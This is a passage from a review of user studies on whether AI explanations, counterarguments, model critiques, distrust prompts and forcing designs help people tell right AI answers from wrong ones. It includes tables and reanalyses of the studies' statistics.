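Palod and colleagues tested several kinds of text on high school graduates. They gave the graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's highly competitive engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to work out the answer.

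Each person saw 8 problems with answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. A correct judgment earned 25 cents. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. They assigned about 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **No explanation:** only the answer.
- **Reasoning trace:** the full chain of thought that DeepSeek-R1 had written before answering.
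- **Summary:** a version of the trace that another model had shortened to under 250 words, similar to what commercial chatbots display.
- **One-sided argument:** up to 250 words by another model, which the researchers had told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong.
- **Two-sided argument:** up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct, and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect.

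The table gives the published acceptance rates and false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The last two columns, calculated from the acceptance rates, show discrimination (d′) and acceptance bias (c) separately.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
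| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Two-sided argument | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw any of the four kinds of text distinguished right answers from wrong ones better (had a higher d′) than people who saw no explanation, and those who saw traces did as well as those who saw two-sided arguments. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided arguments really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Both summaries and two-sided arguments led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they did without an explanation, although the paper describes this as true only of two-sided arguments.

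The paper's introduction makes a more basic error about false trust. It states that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust, but false trust was highest without any explanation. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote and suggests that people who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it. But the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, so the other groups presumably knew just as little. The more natural interpretation is that every kind of text reduced false trust somewhat.

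The two-sided arguments still produced the most promising result. The percentages imply that people accepted 110 of 192 answers both with these arguments and without explanations. Of those 110, 45 were wrong with the arguments and 52 without explanations. The arguments therefore seem to have improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones without changing how willing they were to accept answers. Traces improved this ability about as much, but they also made people more willing to accept answers, so nearly all of the benefit came from accepting more right answers.

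### How certain the exam results are

A difference of 7 wrong answers out of 96 could easily be due to chance. The largest difference in d′ between two groups in the table is 0.42, which is within the 95% margin of error of about 0.5, even if we treat every judgment as independent.

An appendix reports more favourable results from a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems. In that analysis, people were significantly more accurate with two-sided arguments than without explanations (p = 0.032), and accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than people who saw one-sided arguments (p = 0.017). The number of wrong answers people accepted did not differ significantly between two-sided arguments and no explanation (p = 0.156), and accuracy was practically the same with two-sided arguments as with traces (p = 0.93). The researchers did not test false trust.

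Even the two significant results are doubtful. The regression gives an odds ratio of 0.72 for the difference in accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.97. With 192 judgments in each group, a model of this kind cannot produce an interval narrower than about 0.48 to 1.07, which includes 1 and so would not be significant. The interval for one-sided arguments is also too narrow. Simple comparisons of the raw counts give p-values of about 0.15 and 0.12, and the appendix's intervals for the raw differences include zero. The study is therefore best treated as a reason to test two-sided arguments on more people.

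The model's high error rate also favours two-sided arguments. If the model were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would judge 72% of the answers correctly with traces, 71% with one-sided arguments and 66% with two-sided ones. One-sided arguments lead to more correct judgments than two-sided ones whenever the model is right more than about 64% of the time. Two-sided arguments would still be better where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

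Users who cannot solve a problem themselves most need a warning. When people said they could not solve the problem, their judgments were 59% accurate with traces, 57% with two-sided arguments and 47% without explanations. People who said they already knew the answer did better without an explanation (80%) than with two-sided arguments (62%). This might mean that people can abandon a right answer when they read arguments against it, but these subgroups are small.

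### Text that people find unhelpful

After each judgment, participants in the four groups that saw text said whether the text had helped them understand how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer. The share of positive responses was highest for one-sided arguments (83%) and lowest for traces (56.5%), although the traces were the only texts DeepSeek-R1 produced while working out its answer. Another model wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards.

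The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct how people who saw traces responded.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Found the trace helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Found the trace unhelpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer. Almost all of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from the cases where they found the trace unhelpful. An unhelpful trace seems to give a weak form of the warning that an odd explanation is supposed to give. People found the trace unhelpful for 49% of the wrong answers and 38% of the right ones, so an answer with an unhelpful trace had a 56% chance of being wrong, compared with 50% for all answers. Palod and colleagues cite research that found only a loose connection between whether a trace is correct and whether its answer is, which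 would limit how useful such a warning can be.

Even this result is hard to interpret, because participants judged the answer before they rated the trace. Someone who had already rejected an answer for another reason would probably have rated its trace unhelpful, so the rating may be a result of the decision rather than its cause.

In one example of the two-sided arguments, DeepSeek-R1 had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer lists mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but doesn't show that the model made any of them, which is unavoidable when the answer is right. The paper does not report whether the arguments against wrong answers identified the actual mistake. If they also listed only possible mistakes, people would have had little basis for telling right answers from wrong ones.

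### Evidence beside the explanation

In Si and colleagues' study, only the group that saw both ChatGPT's explanation and the Wikipedia paragraphs could compare them. Warren and colleagues instead gave all 208 participants access to the evidence the AI had used. Each person assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, the screen showed a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents that participants could click to open. They could use the AI's prediction or choose to do more research. The verdict was wrong for half of the claims.

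One group saw a verdict explanation, which summarised the evidence for the AI's conclusion. A second saw an uncertainty explanation, which described how agreements and conflicts in the evidence affected the AI's certainty. The third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. This study therefore shows what the reasons add to the bare verdict, which Si and colleagues' experiment does not.

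| | Used a right prediction | Used a wrong prediction | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Verdict explanation | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Uncertainty explanation | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's prediction, and this did not depend on whether the prediction was right. The three groups were almost equally good at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Verdict explanations may have made people slightly more willing to use the prediction, and uncertainty explanations slightly less, but differences this small could be due to chance.

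The uncertainty explanations may have failed because they were hard to read. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI correctly labelled this false, with 31% certainty. Its uncertainty explanation cited a headline denying that a professor had said this as evidence against the claim. It then cited a fragment of the same headline, which repeated the claim's wording, as evidence for the claim. The verdict explanation was much clearer. According to it, the original quotation was about badly placed windmills, and a windmill at a good site could repay the energy within three years.

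Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people can easily see the evidence. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every evidence document, and only three people across all groups opened none. One participant wrote: "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." But every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show that it prevented over-reliance. The task may also have made people more cautious than usual, because anyone who was unsure could choose more research without deciding that the AI was wrong.

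People also seem to have read explanations in place of some of the documents. Only 55% of people with uncertainty explanations and 57% of those with verdict explanations opened all the documents. Skipping documents did not clearly make people worse at rejecting wrong predictions here, but it could if an explanation misreports the evidence and they can only find the error by reading the document.

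*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun's doctoral thesis, includes the same experiment as its user study. Its finding that trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI therefore comes from the same 208 people. That finding needs caution because Warren and colleagues report a positive correlation between trust and following the AI overall (0.43), but a negative one within each of the three groups (−0.17 to −0.35). The groups followed the AI at similar rates, so differences between them are unlikely to explain the reversal, and one set of figures is probably a mistake.

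### Advice on used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of short written reasons more precisely. 240 people with experience of buying used cars judged whether the prices in 16 German listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 advised them after assessing the photographs and technical details. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time, according to three car experts. Half the participants also saw written reasons for the advice.

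People followed correct advice significantly more often with explanations (74.6% of cases) than without them (69.9%). They overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.515). Each condition included 480 judgments of wrong advice, so this null result is more informative than those of the smaller studies. Given the confidence interval, explanations could have lowered the rate of overriding wrong advice to about 32% or raised it to about 44%, so a large improvement is unlikely.

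Explanations raised overall accuracy by about 3 percentage points, which the researchers count as support for their hypothesis that explanations improve appropriate reliance. But they warn that the gain does not mean people became better at telling right advice from wrong advice. Participants could have scored 75% by always following the AI, but the four groups scored between 62% and 67%. When participants overrode the advice, they were wrong to do so about twice as often as they were right.

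Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 2.3 points in this study when people saw one-sided text instead of a bare answer. It also rose in the two other studies that made this comparison, by 3.8 points in Palod and colleagues' experiment and 4.0 points in Warren and colleagues'. None of these increases was significant on its own. Together, they fit a small increase in over-reliance better than a reduction, but the tasks differ too much to combine the figures into one estimate.

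Mishra and colleagues also tested whether people would notice a conflict within the AI's assessment. Half of the participants in each group saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, as well as the overall advice. The separate verdicts made people more likely to follow correct advice but less likely to override wrong advice, which they did in 35.8% of cases, compared with 41.9% without them. The change came from listings where the two verdicts agreed, which people seem to have taken as confirmation. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing the conflict did not change people's decisions.

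Mishra and colleagues deliberately chose listings for which the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. People in this experiment therefore had no reason to distrust the advice when the verdicts conflicted, and it was a mistake to treat agreement as confirmation. In a system where conflicting verdicts accompany more errors, showing them could give people a useful warning, but this experiment does not show whether people would learn to use the warning.

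## Showing reasons against a prediction, and telling users to be suspicious

Most explanations give reasons for a prediction, so a user who wants reasons against it has to find them herself. A designer can supply those reasons, for example from a second model that disagrees. The designer can also change how the user approaches the prediction, by telling her to be suspicious or by making her answer before she sees it. In some experiments, both kinds of intervention led people to accept fewer wrong predictions, but often because they accepted fewer predictions overall, whether right or wrong. The two-sided arguments in the 2026 exam study seemed to avoid this problem, although their advantage could be due to chance.

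### Explanations from a model that disagrees

Two models trained on the same data can be about equally accurate and still disagree on particular cases. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) uses such disagreements to produce arguments against a prediction. If one model labels a hotel review genuine and another labels it fake, an explanation of the second label is a dissenting explanation for the first. Any explanation method can produce one. The paper compares the user to a judge who should hear both sides before deciding.

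They tested the idea with 178 people, who each judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw the same classifier's predictions, 8 of which were wrong. One group saw only the predictions, and a second also saw the words that LIME identified as supporting each one. A third group saw those words, a line stating that another model predicted the opposite, and the words supporting that model's prediction. The fourth saw the words that counted for and against the classifier's prediction, and nothing from a second model.

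The table compares the second and third groups. The published averages give over-reliance and accuracy, and the other figures follow from them.

| | Supporting explanation only | Supporting and dissenting explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions accepted | 60.6% | 49.1% |
| Right predictions accepted | 73% | 62% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 59.3% | 57.6% |
| d′ | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| c | −0.43 | −0.14 |

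Reingold and colleagues conclude that dissenting explanations reduce over-reliance without significantly reducing accuracy. Both are true, but the explanations did not make people better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. On average, each person accepted 0.9 fewer wrong predictions and 1.3 fewer right ones, about what they would have achieved by rejecting more predictions at random. Accuracy stayed about the same mainly because the classifier was wrong so often in this study. If it had been right 80% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong predictions at the same rates as in the study, dissenting explanations would have lowered their accuracy from 66% to 60%.

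The arguments themselves may not have caused the change. No group saw the second model's label without its highlighted words, so people may have reacted only to being told that another model disagreed. The fourth group's results support this interpretation. This group saw evidence against each prediction from the same model that made it, and accepted 59.5% of the wrong predictions, almost as many as the group with one-sided explanations. Reingold and colleagues acknowledge that the difference might come from the framing rather than the highlighted words.

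Disagreement between the two models could itself be a useful warning, but the pilot study could not show this because the models disagreed on all 20 reviews. In normal use they would agree on most. In the paper's later experiments, a neural network disagreed with an 88%-accurate classifier on 8.7% of about 320 test reviews, and was right on about 40% of the 38 reviews that the classifier got wrong. These figures imply about 28 disagreements, with the classifier wrong in about 15 of them. The classifier was therefore wrong about 55% of the time when the two models disagreed, compared with 8% when they agreed.

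Because ordinary models disagree on so few cases, Reingold and colleagues also developed ways to create more disagreement. One trains the second model, g, with a penalty for agreeing with the first model, f:

L = average of ℓ(g(x), y) + λ · average of ℓ(g(x), opposite of f(x))

Here ℓ is the loss for a single case, y is the correct label, and λ sets how strongly the training rewards disagreement. Another method gives extra weight to the training cases that f got wrong. When these cases had 51 times the normal weight, the models disagreed on 14.9% of the reviews, but g corrected no more of f's errors than before. Only about 32% of the disputed predictions were then wrong.

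A third method can produce a dissenting explanation for almost any prediction. It adds the case to the training data with the opposite label and trains a new model. With 320 training reviews, this reversed the prediction 91% of the time, and the new model was still 84% accurate overall. But if every prediction comes with a dissenting explanation, having one is no longer a sign of error. The user has to decide which argument is better, and the pilot study gives little evidence that highlighted words help her do that.

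### Evidence for and against every option

Users who see a dissenting explanation still see a recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes removing the recommendation. It describes two imaginary friends with good judgement. Bluster always gives an answer and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Most decision aids resemble Bluster, and Miller argues that they should be more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

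His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. Of seven possible diagnoses, the tool highlights the three that are reasonably likely, without ranking them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then examine the other diagnoses in the same way.

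As part of his argument, Miller cites a study of how trainee anaesthetists made diagnoses. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about all of them did not do much better. The best trainees quickly chose a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. Conventional explanations are little help with that search because they give reasons for the recommended answer. Miller accepts that people who ignore explanations might also ignore evidence, and that his approach probably takes more mental effort. He recommends it for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider.

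Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of the proposal with 302 people who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Their evidence came from a formula called weight of evidence:

woe(h | xᵢ) = log [ P(xᵢ | h) / P(xᵢ | not h) ]

The hypothesis h is a price category, and xᵢ is a feature of the house. Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are new, compared with 20% of other houses. Being new then has a weight of log(0.6/0.2) = log 3, or about 1.1, which is evidence for a high price. A negative weight would be evidence against a high price.

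One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw evidence for and against all three prices, also without the prediction. Each person judged 12 houses, and the model was wrong about half of them. The values of d′ and c in the table come from the published averages.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
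|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right predictions | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| d′ | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| c | −0.78 | −0.16 | −0.39 |
| Average time for the study | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Evidence on all three prices made people disagree with the model more often, especially when it was wrong. Compared with the group that saw predictions, each person agreed on average with 1.2 fewer wrong predictions and 0.4 fewer right ones, and took no longer. This tradeoff would be worse with a more accurate model. If the model were right 90% of the time and people agreed at the same rates as in the study, they would reject about three more right predictions for each additional wrong one they rejected.

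The improvement in d′ is harder to interpret because people did not see the predictions. Someone who is good at pricing houses will agree with right predictions more often than wrong ones without any help, and Le and colleagues had no group that worked alone. People who disagreed with a wrong prediction could also still be wrong, because there were two other prices to choose from. The Brier score, a direct measure of people's judgements, improved only from 0.29 to 0.27. It penalises confidence in wrong answers, and zero is the best possible score.

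In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. Some who saw evidence on all three prices noticed that it was about equally strong for two of them, and recognised that the model was uncertain. But for one house, the evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Le and colleagues report that all participants chose medium, but the true price was high. The evidence comes from the same model as the hidden prediction, so it can mislead people just as badly when the model is confidently wrong.

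Benk and Miller found a larger increase in time and no clear gain in accuracy. In their word-theme experiment, people who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. They were not significantly better at detecting whether the theme was present. Their bias stayed close to that of people without AI help, so removing the recommendation seems to have prevented the shift in bias that recommendations caused.

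### Critiques written by a model

A language model can also look for specific flaws in an output. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without help. The critiques also helped with summaries that human writers had deliberately made misleading.

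McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained similar critics for computer code. The critics caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review the code. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as critics alone and reported fewer false ones.

Counting the flaws that people find is not enough to measure how well they distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and that a critic reports a serious flaw in 16 of them. If it also reports serious flaws in 8 of the 80 right answers, two-thirds of the answers it criticises are wrong, but if it does so in 40 of them, only 29% are. A user who rejected every criticised answer would catch the same 16 errors in both cases, but would also reject 8 right answers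 in the first case and 40 in the second.

Unlike a general warning, a critique gives the user something specific to check. A programmer who reads that a loop stops one step too early can look at the loop, so a good critique makes the prediction easier to verify. It helps less if she can't tell a real flaw from an invented one, or if the critic reports so many flaws that she stops checking.

### Distrust as a separate attitude

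Changing what the user sees may not be enough if she doesn't look for problems. Some researchers therefore want to encourage distrust, which they distinguish from low trust. Visser and colleagues draw on Lewicki, McAllister and Bies, who studied relationships in organisations and proposed in 1998 that trust and distrust are related but separate dimensions. Trust depends on expecting the other party to do something beneficial, and distrust on expecting it to do something harmful. Someone with low trust lacks hope and confidence, while someone with high distrust is wary and vigilant.

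Trust and distrust can therefore exist together. A person with high levels of both pursues the benefits of a relationship while watching for its risks. A doctor might use a pneumonia model for most patients but check its reasons whenever a patient has asthma. On a single scale from trust to distrust, she would appear somewhere in the middle, with a colleague who has no opinion of the model. The usual definitions of trust leave out her watchfulness, so Visser and colleagues think a separate concept is needed.

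There is some evidence that distrust can change how people think. In experiments by Posten and Gino, distrust led people to notice differences and improved their memory. In one of these experiments, people accepted more misinformation when the researchers had encouraged trust. Mayo proposes in a review that distrust brings alternative possibilities to mind. These habits would be useful to someone checking an AI's prediction, but the studies were not about AI.

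The two-dimensional view has had little testing. Visser and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Vaske's review, which found that work on the view mostly repeats common-sense assumptions instead of providing evidence. Even if the view is correct, a wary user may not be good at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The doctor's wariness helps her because it concerns asthma, where the model fails. If she were equally wary of every prediction, she would only reject more of them.

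### Telling people to be suspicious

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested whether encouraging distrust helps people who receive wrong advice. Its four experiments had 131 participants in total. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out, and others judged whether images were real or AI-generated. Everyone first classified 216 images alone. In a later session, they classified images with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right about 90% of the time at first, then its accuracy dropped in steps to 45% before returning to 90%.

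Before the second session, the researchers told all participants that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. They also told half of them that human intuition was a useful guide to those errors, and advised them to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. Nobody saw explanations. The table gives the share of cases where participants' answers matched the advice, and the d′ and c calculated from those shares.

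| | Advised to be cautious | Not advised to be cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| d′ | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| c | −0.45 | −0.49 |

The instruction to be cautious had little effect. Peters and Scharlau also compared how well each person classified the images with and without advice. People told to be cautious gained slightly less from right advice, and the researchers' analysis supports this difference. They may also have lost slightly less from wrong advice, but this difference was too small to be reliable. The instruction helped in only one of the four experiments.

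People who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.32) but also gained less from right advice (−0.26), as one would expect if distrust mostly made people less willing to accept advice. When the advice got worse, trust fell and distrust rose, and neither recovered after the advice improved. Yet participants' performance returned to its earlier level, which suggests that they went back to using the advice much as before.

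The experiments tested a mild instruction given before the task, so a stronger or repeated one might work better. Peters and Scharlau cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen reduced over-reliance. More importantly, the participants told to be cautious could inspect only the image and the label. An instruction to be suspicious may be more useful when people can also check the reasons for a prediction. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because Adebayo and colleagues found that a warning about spurious signals made people more suspicious of sound and faulty models alike. However, participants in that study judged whole models rather than individual predictions.

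The same reservation applies to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, in which people classified samples by their proportions of dark and light cells. The AI gave wrong advice on one type of sample. In the first phase, people who knew about the risk of error misclassified 32% of these samples, compared with 35% for those who did not. The difference was larger in the second phase, when the rates were 15% and 24%. The paper interprets its results as evidence that warnings reduce how much people acquire an AI's bias. The warning seems to have done little in the first phase, since people working without AI help misclassified only 4% of these samples.

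In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) aim for "healthy distrust", a careful attitude that does not lead people to reject AI outright. They cite Mayo's warning that distrust is a "double-edged sword", because it can also lead people to neglect correct information. Mayo recommends encouraging people to pause before they accept or reject a claim. Peters and colleagues tested whether wrong labels affect visual attention, since an effect might indicate that people sense an error before they can name it. Wrong labels reduced the overall speed at which people processed the images, but the researchers found no sign that this helped people judge the labels afterwards.

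### Making people answer first

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people's quick judgements to make them think more carefully. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the method to fields such as medicine and aviation, where people use checklists or have to suggest an alternative diagnosis before they accept the first one.

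In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three forcing designs for AI advice. In one, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's prediction, and could then change it. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the prediction, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. These designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations alone. But people trusted and liked them less, and the benefit was greatest for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

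Miller adds that overall performance did not differ significantly between the forcing designs and the simpler ones. If people reject more wrong predictions without becoming more accurate overall, they may also be rejecting more right ones, or the improvement may be too small to detect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that forcing reduces over-reliance, but not that it helps people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

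Le and colleagues got a clearer result for another forcing design, which hides the prediction but shows the evidence for it. People who saw only the evidence agreed with wrong predictions 20 percentage points less often than people who saw the prediction, and with right ones 23 points less often. Their d′ was also lower, at 0.12 compared with 0.28. Le and colleagues say people often ignored the evidence because they had trouble interpreting it without knowing which price it supported.

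Answering first can also lead experts to ignore good advice. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who gave their own answer first were less likely to use an AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which forcing made people more inclined to defer to the AI, and links this to "alert fatigue" among doctors, who may stop thinking about an interruption if they have to dismiss it dozens of times a day.

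Asking the user questions may work better than making her wait. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to an AI's suggestions, including questions generated by the AI. With the questions, people became more likely to follow right suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones, an improvement in discrimination. But everyone used the AI without the questions first, so practice could explain some of the improvement.
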